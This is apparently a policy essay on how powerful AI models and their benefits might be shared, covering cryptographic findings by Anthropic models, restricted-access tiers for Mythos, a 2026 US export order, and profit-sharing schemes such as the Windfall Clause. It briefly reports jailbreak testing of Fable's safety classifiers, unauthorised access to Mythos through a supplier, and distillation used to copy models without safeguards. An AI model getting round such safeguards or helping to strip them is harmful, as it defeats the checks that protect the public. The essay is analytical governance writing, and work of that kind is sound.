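The danger of releasing a new model depends on how much it adds to what people can already download. A model no more capable than existing open ones adds little danger, even if criminals use it, because they could have used the existing ones. The first open model with a new dangerous capability may add a lot. A developer should therefore compare its model with the best open models, not only with frontier models.

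The safety of publishing also depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against. Each additional person with access to such a technology would make the microbe's release more likely, and giving everyone access would not put defenders on equal terms with attackers.

Computer security is less one-sided, because attackers and defenders look for the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. The researchers also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.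 Neither finding affected systems in use.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and given advance copies of the research to the US government and industry partners. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the American standards process on 29 July, a day after publication. If the model's weights had been open, designers everywhere could have used the model to check their own systems, but people with no intention of warning them could also have used it to find flaws. The case for delaying release is strongest when defenders need time to act, and weakens once they have had it.

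### Can safety knowledge travel alone?

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. The case for publishing these techniques therefore depends largely on how often developers can do so without also revealing ways to make AI more capable.

Research that makes AI safer is sometimes hard to separate from research that makes it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful and therefore easier to sell.

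Nuclear weapons provide a more encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on a study by Jeffrey Ding to explain why this was possible. Both countries gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

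A more complicated device would have been harder to share. Engineers rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill they learn by working together and seldom write down. To pass it on, they might have to visit each other's laboratories, where they would see much more than the device they came to discuss. The same problem could arise in AI. A laboratory can describe the idea behind a monitoring system in a paper, but an engineer who helps a rival install one may need to know how the rival's models work.

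Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than the country itself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into shared software. They then compare four areas of research.

Some researchers consider protocols one of the easier areas for international cooperation. These are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Countries can base them on widely known information, so cooperation reveals few secrets, although governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies.

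Research on verification is the other area that is easier to share. Verification checks a claim that someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, so research on it need not reveal how to build a better model. An inspector could still learn about a data centre's defences. A rival could also hide a flaw in the verification methods that lets it fake compliance, but developing the methods in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that danger.

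Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of how much a model knows about biological weapons would also help someone who wanted to build a model for making such weapons, because they could use the test to measure their progress.

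Another difficulty with shared infrastructure is that researchers who receive computing time for safety experiments could use it to train a dangerous model. Testing software is less of a problem, and an international network of government safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean tools in a joint exercise.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious. It suggests that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and to discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. This matches what Bucknall and colleagues say about protocols, but it seems to rule out joint research on verification. That would be a large loss, because neither side is likely to trust a verification method that the other developed alone. The nuclear case supports a middle position,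 since the United States did share technical knowledge, but only of a basic kind.

Researchers have continued to work together even though their governments cooperate much less. China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still was when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Contacts between experts are useful even when they produce no immediate agreement. RAND notes that they can be critical to later cooperation, as they were with permissive action links.

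Such contacts have to be maintained. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

Even when safety knowledge can be shared without revealing how to build more capable systems, developers may not use it. In the race models, making a system safer reduces its performance. A published technique that makes a system a hundred times slower would do little good in a close race, because a developer that adopted it would lose. The most valuable techniques to publish are those that barely reduce performance, since even a developer that cares only about winning has no reason to refuse them.

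### The lattice results of November 2026

Anthropic faced a more delicate publication decision later in 2026. Its unreleased Claude models had found new results about lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, like the corners of a three-dimensional grid but in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography is secure only if certain problems about these points are hard to solve. Some systems use lattices with extra mathematical structure, which makes them more efficient but may give attackers more to exploit.

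Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, released its verdict the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company had shared the findings with several members of the group two weeks earlier.

The main result is a new quantum attack on problems like those underlying structured lattice systems, including two standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because of this attack, longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. But at the key lengths now in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are also far from practical, and it would have to run on a large quantum computer. Other findings strengthened the case for systems based on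 unstructured lattices.

CIRG advised organisations to continue replacing their old cryptography, because a quantum computer could break it with far less effort than the new attack requires. It also recommended using the strongest available settings, combining systems that rely on different mathematics, and designing software so that its owners can replace a broken system quickly. Otto (2026), writing for a general audience in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, similarly concluded that the work weakened the mathematics behind the two standards only slightly. NIST (December 2026) said on 3 December, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it remained confident in its standards.

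Publishing the result was reasonable on this evidence. Nobody could use the attack against a real system, and defenders, who may need years to replace their cryptography, can plan better if they know which designs are at risk. The result might not have stayed secret for long anyway, since another developer's model could have found it.

Publishing still carried some risk. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and the published version gives everyone a starting point. Rivals could also infer from the papers how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are, and such disclosures can intensify a close race.

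The same week, however, officials chose not to publish another set of discoveries, which concerned cryptography that people use now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had described them as separate from Anthropic's work. American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to switch to post-quantum systems faster. Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that joined the US National Security Agency (NSA) in that appeal, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

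The officials published a warning and kept the method secret. This can work in cryptography because an organisation can replace a vulnerable system without knowing how to break it. Secrecy protects people during the replacement, when publishing the method might help attackers more than defenders.

But the public has to take the warning on trust. Mathematicians anywhere can check Anthropic's published results, but a bank in Lagos cannot judge how urgent the officials' advice is or whether following it is worth the cost. Foreign governments have another reason to be suspicious, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and could use a weakness it has not disclosed.

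Early knowledge of a weakness is a benefit that few people now receive. An international institution could share such findings in advance with more countries' security agencies and with the maintainers of widely used software. Each new recipient could protect more people but could also leak the findings.

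## Can a powerful model be shared through restricted access?

A developer whose model finds a flaw in widely used software can warn its maintainers. It can also give them restricted access to the model, while keeping the weights, so that they can look for other flaws. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a family of models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its choice of users led to complaints in Europe, and the American government then briefly barred all foreigners from using the newest version.

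### How a user gets access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work as they stood in late 2026. An administrator applies on behalf of an organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing its security work. The administrator also shows an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply for themselves, but only for the lowest of three tiers. Users of the free service cannot join the programme.

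| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

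Organisations in the upper two tiers must run background checks on their staff. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons why Anthropic might refuse an applicant. Anthropic considers whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, so it could refuse a hospital with excellent security because of the laws in the hospital's country. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for the top tier with the US government.

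Anthropic normally keeps a user's requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flagged activity. If the company sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

None of this is possible with open weights. Restricted access is therefore safer if the company vets users well and notices misuse, but it reaches far fewer people. It is also less private. A bank that uses Mythos to search its own software for weaknesses sends a record of them to Anthropic's servers, whereas with an open model it could keep the results on its own machines. Anthropic is working on a system that would let eligible customers store this data in cloud infrastructure they control.

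Restricted access can reach more people through approved security firms. With separate permission, a firm's staff can use the model for customers, who receive a finished report and never use the model directly. A trusted firm in Nairobi could serve many hospitals that would not qualify for access themselves.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that the company withheld the model because AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted the organisations behind the most important software to fix its flaws first.

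Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and began with about 50 partners. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

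By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many were still within the 90 days the industry usually allows for repairs, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they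 could not keep up. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 fixed.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

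A week later, Anthropic made a new model available to many more people by restricting its dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. It released the model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users got the full model for their ordinary work.

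The arrangement relies on the classifiers, and Anthropic decided for itself when they were good enough. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it judged that its safeguards were ready. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of requests. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

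### The American order of June 2026

The US government disagreed with Anthropic's judgement. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Congress to the Commerce Secretary, also describes a licence requirement under the export control law of 2018. An American official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the department had sent the order.

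The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The table separates the government's decisions from the company's.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Require a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Switch off both models for everyone |
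| 26 June | Commerce Department | Drop the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | Withdraw the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Restore Fable 5 worldwide |

In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he announced that a licence was no longer required, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

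Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. According to Axios, the administration said Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had failed to take them seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

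President Trump had signed a separate executive order on AI on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had other tools if they did not cooperate, so the June letter makes the voluntary scheme harder to refuse.

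In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. But the June letter treated remote use of a model as an export. If courts accept this view, the US government could decide which foreigners may use any American model, even if the weights never leave the country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

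The episode is also better evidence about dependence than the lists of countries where companies never offered their chatbots, because these customers already had the models and lost them within hours. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few organisations can have relied on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do much more harm.

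After the controls ended, it became harder to tell the company's decisions from the government's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved it. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by the start of September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos remained limited to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened the three tiers to applications and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier.

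Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same division. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Users still need permission for Mythos, although its price fell by about two-thirds in seven months, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

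### Who had to wait?

Before June, no organisation in Europe outside the United Kingdom had early access to Mythos, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. The European Union had been asking for it since April. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos.

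On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. But according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, ENISA had only received an offer, and the two sides still had to agree how to make access secure. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* explains that one question was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. Logs help a developer catch criminals, but public agencies worry that the same logs could show a foreign company where their defences are weak.

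ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* (2026) says that the agency could use the model only for defence and did not have the newer version 5.1. The American licence requirement lasted 18 days, so it explains only part of the delay. The negotiations took months, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, did not receive version 5.1 at that stage.

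Banks also had unequal access. JPMorganChase was a partner from the start. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British banks would soon get access, but at the end of May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said access had still not been worked out. Bailey argued that banks are too closely connected for each country to handle this risk alone. Kutler and Weldon also quote Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, who said banks of all sizes were worried about access.

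Glasswing was meant to give its partners a head start over attackers, but it also gave them one over other defenders. Some of the benefit still reaches non-partners. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update is safer too. But when a bank repairs its own payment software, a smaller rival gains nothing and may become the easier target. The case for early access is therefore stronger for makers of shared software than for one bank among many.

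The head start may also be short. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A month later, Kutler and Weldon mentioned claims that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, already rivalled Fable 5. Delaying a release gives maintainers more time, but those who had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws lacked people to do the repairs.

### Leaks and distillation

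Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview in the month it launched. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that works on AI training, to guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

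If the report is accurate, Anthropic vetted its customers more carefully than it controlled its suppliers, and its monitoring failed to stop the intruders for two weeks. Restricted access still limited the damage, because the intruders could use the model but apparently did not have its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut them off once it found how they were getting in.

Distillation is harder to stop because it needs only the model's answers. A rival sends many requests to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way for developers in authoritarian countries. Fable's classifiers screen for such attempts, and an older model answers the suspicious requests. The rival can still train on the older model's answers, but it gains less from each one.

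Distillation could defeat the purpose of restricted access, since the rival could release the resulting model without safeguards. How serious this is depends on how much of a model's ability passes to the copy, which is disputed. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July talks as a standard technique. One American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

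The Chinese officials have a point, since distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict its use for building competing models. But their defence does not address the danger of a copy without safeguards, which would exist even if everyone accepted distillation as fair. Vetting offers some protection, because a strange pattern of requests is easier to notice among 75 named users than among the millions who use a public model. Fable is therefore the more likely target for distillation, but its classifiers withhold most answers on dangerous subjects.

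### Would the Oxford framework have settled these disputes?

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to widen access without spreading dangerous capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in December 2025, four months before Glasswing began. The framework has three parts: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and building the skills to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries in the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America) need before they can benefit.

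The framework would have been most useful when Anthropic chose its partners. Concern about dangerous capabilities supports the decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Concern about fair access counts against the way Anthropic selected organisations in June, when it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting by the number of people affected is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it would pass over the national payment system of a country with 20 million inhabitants, even though an attack could stop nearly all the country's trade. A fairer scheme could also consider the share of a country's population that would suffer and help the operator meet the security requirements.

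An agreed standard of readiness might have shortened ENISA's wait, because ENISA would have known in advance which controls it needed and what Anthropic could log, and the two sides would have had less to negotiate. Anthropic's published tiers now partly serve as such a standard, but the company wrote the rules and can change them. The European Commission and ENISA are preparing their own plan for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

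The framework could not have prevented the order of 12 June. The Commerce Department acted under American law, and a principle of fair access does not bind it. Foreign users would need a commitment from the US government, perhaps a promise to give notice and reasons before cutting off an approved defender. The government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it believed in June that it was facing one.

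The remaining part of the framework, redistribution, applies to the shortage of people to repair software. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and partners could spend the credits only on its model. By May, the model was finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Giving maintainers more money might have protected the public better than giving more partners access to the model.

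## How could the money be shared?

People other than software maintainers could also use more money, and money is harder to misuse than a powerful model. Companies could promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous, investors around the world could own shares in AI developers, or governments could tax AI and spend the proceeds.

| Route | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives | Who can stop it |
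|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company that has signed a contract | Annual profit above 0.1% of world output | Anyone a chosen distributor selects, in any country | The company, by evading or breaking the contract |
| Share ownership | The company, after investors have bought in | Dividends, or a rise in the share price | Shareholders | The board, which can withhold dividends, and the host government, which can restrict foreign owners |
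| Taxes and public funds | Companies or their investors | Whatever the law specifies, such as a profit or a sale of shares | Mostly residents of the taxing country | The legislature, perhaps under pressure from the companies |

### A promise made before the profits arrive

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a contract for AI companies to sign while huge profits are still unlikely. Each company that signed would promise to donate a rising share of its annual pre-tax profit once that profit passed set fractions of world output. Because the thresholds rise with world output, economic growth alone would not make an ordinary profit count as a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the brackets below as an illustration and expect others to improve them.

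| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year, a round number somewhat below the real one, and that a company makes $3 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion. It owes 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2 trillion, which is $400 billion. The total is $409 billion, about 14% of the profit. Divided equally among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, this would give each person about $580 for the year.

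Anthropic is far from owing such a sum. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so even with no costs the company would miss the lowest profit threshold of roughly $100 billion. The 20% rate starts at about $1 trillion. But revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so Anthropic could approach these thresholds quickly if its profits also grew.

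An older company may be the first to owe money, because the clause counts profits from every line of business. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profit at about 0.06% of world output, and the largest technology companies have grown much larger since then.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that the clause's thresholds are so high that it starts to work only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. But the thresholds are high to make the promise cheap enough for a company to sign.

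O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the promise's cost with a company that has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10% a year, because investors care less about distant costs, and multiply by the 1% chance. This gives a cost of about $650 million in today's terms, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests and courts judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it.

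The cost of signing rises steeply as the windfall comes closer. By the same method, signing would cost a company about $170 billion if it had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years. The companies most likely to owe the money therefore have the least reason to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

They think a company might sign anyway, to attract researchers, please customers and make governments less likely to seize its assets. They mention a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, the company was worried about criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese, whom the money was meant to help, had no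 part in that decision.

A modern clause would need a better distributor, the body that receives and spends the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open. The distributor might divide the money by country or by population, or help the poorest first, and the public might elect some of its managers. Another version would let the company's chief executive direct the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that this could raise the share of profits under the executive's control from a few percent to perhaps half. The executive could not spend the donations on personal luxuries but could probably spend them on political causes, and so would have more to gain from winning the AI race.

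### Would a company keep the promise?

A company that owed $409 billion would try hard to avoid paying. It might record the profit in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the contract to the whole corporate group. It might pay the money to shareholders first, but American law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's liabilities. It might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would be worse off unless the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth to the seller before any donation.

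That reply is weaker if the AI is sold early, while its success is still uncertain. The price could then fall below the 20% bracket, and the buyer could later earn the windfall without owing anything.

A company can also avoid reporting a profit by spending its income. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that spends on this scale could become very powerful while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider linking donations to a company's market value, which managers are less likely to hold down because shareholders would object. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it had earned nothing.

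The AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that lawyers could close every loophole. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with an annual profit of $11 trillion and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause. Under the illustrative brackets, however, with world output at $100 trillion, the company would owe only about $2.3 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that. But if the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could still outspend them 230,000 to one. Leike was unsure whether any legal case had ever involved a ratio far above 1,000 to one.

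One reader replied that each extra dollar spent on lawyers achieves less than the last, and that the outcome depends more on the judge and the evidence. This reply works well if the fight stays in court, but less well if the company can also spend the money on persuading legislators to change the law.

Breaking the contract openly might also be cheaper than keeping it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student writing about English law, considers a company that breaks its promise before the windfall arrives, perhaps by selling its technology to an innocent buyer. A court would have to estimate the distributor's loss, and if the judge regarded a windfall as remote and speculative, the damages would be small. By breaking the contract, the company would therefore replace a certain payment with one it might never have to make.

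The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, though the company would try to fill it with AI sceptics. Another suggestion is to promise shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise to deliver something unique. O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about American courts, which have traditionally favoured charities that sue over a broken pledge.

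A company may also be able to change its promise lawfully. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a model that O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent for the clause. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Handing over shares at the start avoids many of these problems, because the company has no later payment to dodge. Anthropic announced such a plan on 18 October 2026. It pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, but did not say in the announcement how the fund would be governed (The Stochastic Parrot, *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval*, 2026). The fund received 846.8 million shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic first sold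 shares to the public in November. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth about $110 billion at the same price.

Anthropic would have paid nothing so far under the Windfall Clause, so the fund is much better for anyone who wants money shared soon. But the fund is small compared with global need. If it spent 4% of its value each year, it could give $2.8 billion, or $4 for each person in extreme poverty. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay no dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise cash, and it would have less to give if the share price fell.

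### Could the world own the developers?

Bostrom's proposal gives investors everywhere a chance to share in the profits without waiting for a windfall. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers how to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The model has five elements:

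1. One or more companies develop AGI and encourage people and institutions in many countries to buy their shares.
2. Laws and commitments make it harder for governments to seize the companies.
3. The companies adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary firms.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, perhaps as a partner in the project.
5. States add international agreements where these are desirable and feasible.

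In Bostrom's example, any one foreign country might own up to 20% of the company. Anyone could buy basic shares with one vote each, while shares with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The company could place data centres in several countries, and those countries might seize them as a last resort if the United States broke the agreement.

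Bostrom argues that global share ownership would include more people than an American government project. About 95.8% of the world's population lives outside the United States, and a nationalised project would exclude them from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

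The difference is small, and a farmer in Malawi with no savings gets nothing in either case. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. But a government that can barely pay its teachers is unlikely to invest much in American technology companies.

Selling shares also differs from giving them away. Judging by the shares in Anthropic's fund, the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Investors who bought at that price paid for the profits the market already expected, so they will do well if Anthropic exceeds those expectations and may lose money if it falls short. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The money therefore went first from investors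 to the developer. Some of the buyers were Anthropic's own suppliers, including Google, which invested about $10 billion.

Bostrom argues more convincingly that the model is practical. Companies, stock markets and property law already exist, whereas a new international organisation might take years or decades to build. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a financial reason to defend the arrangement. Bostrom hopes it would make rival states somewhat less eager to race, although a state that fears for its security may not accept dividends as a substitute for its own AI.

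Critics of the model can reply that owning shares gives people little control over dangerous decisions. Managers usually decide whether to train a larger model and whether to release one that has failed a test. Bostrom accepts that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions.

Anthropic's share structure is a good test because investors can now buy shares in a leading developer on a stock exchange. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, with Lichtenberg's account.

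| Class of share | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
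| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The public can buy only Class A shares, and Anthropic warns in the filing that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The one exception is when most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their controlling share, in which case its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The co-founders also hold many Class A shares, so outsiders do not hold all of the 49.9%.

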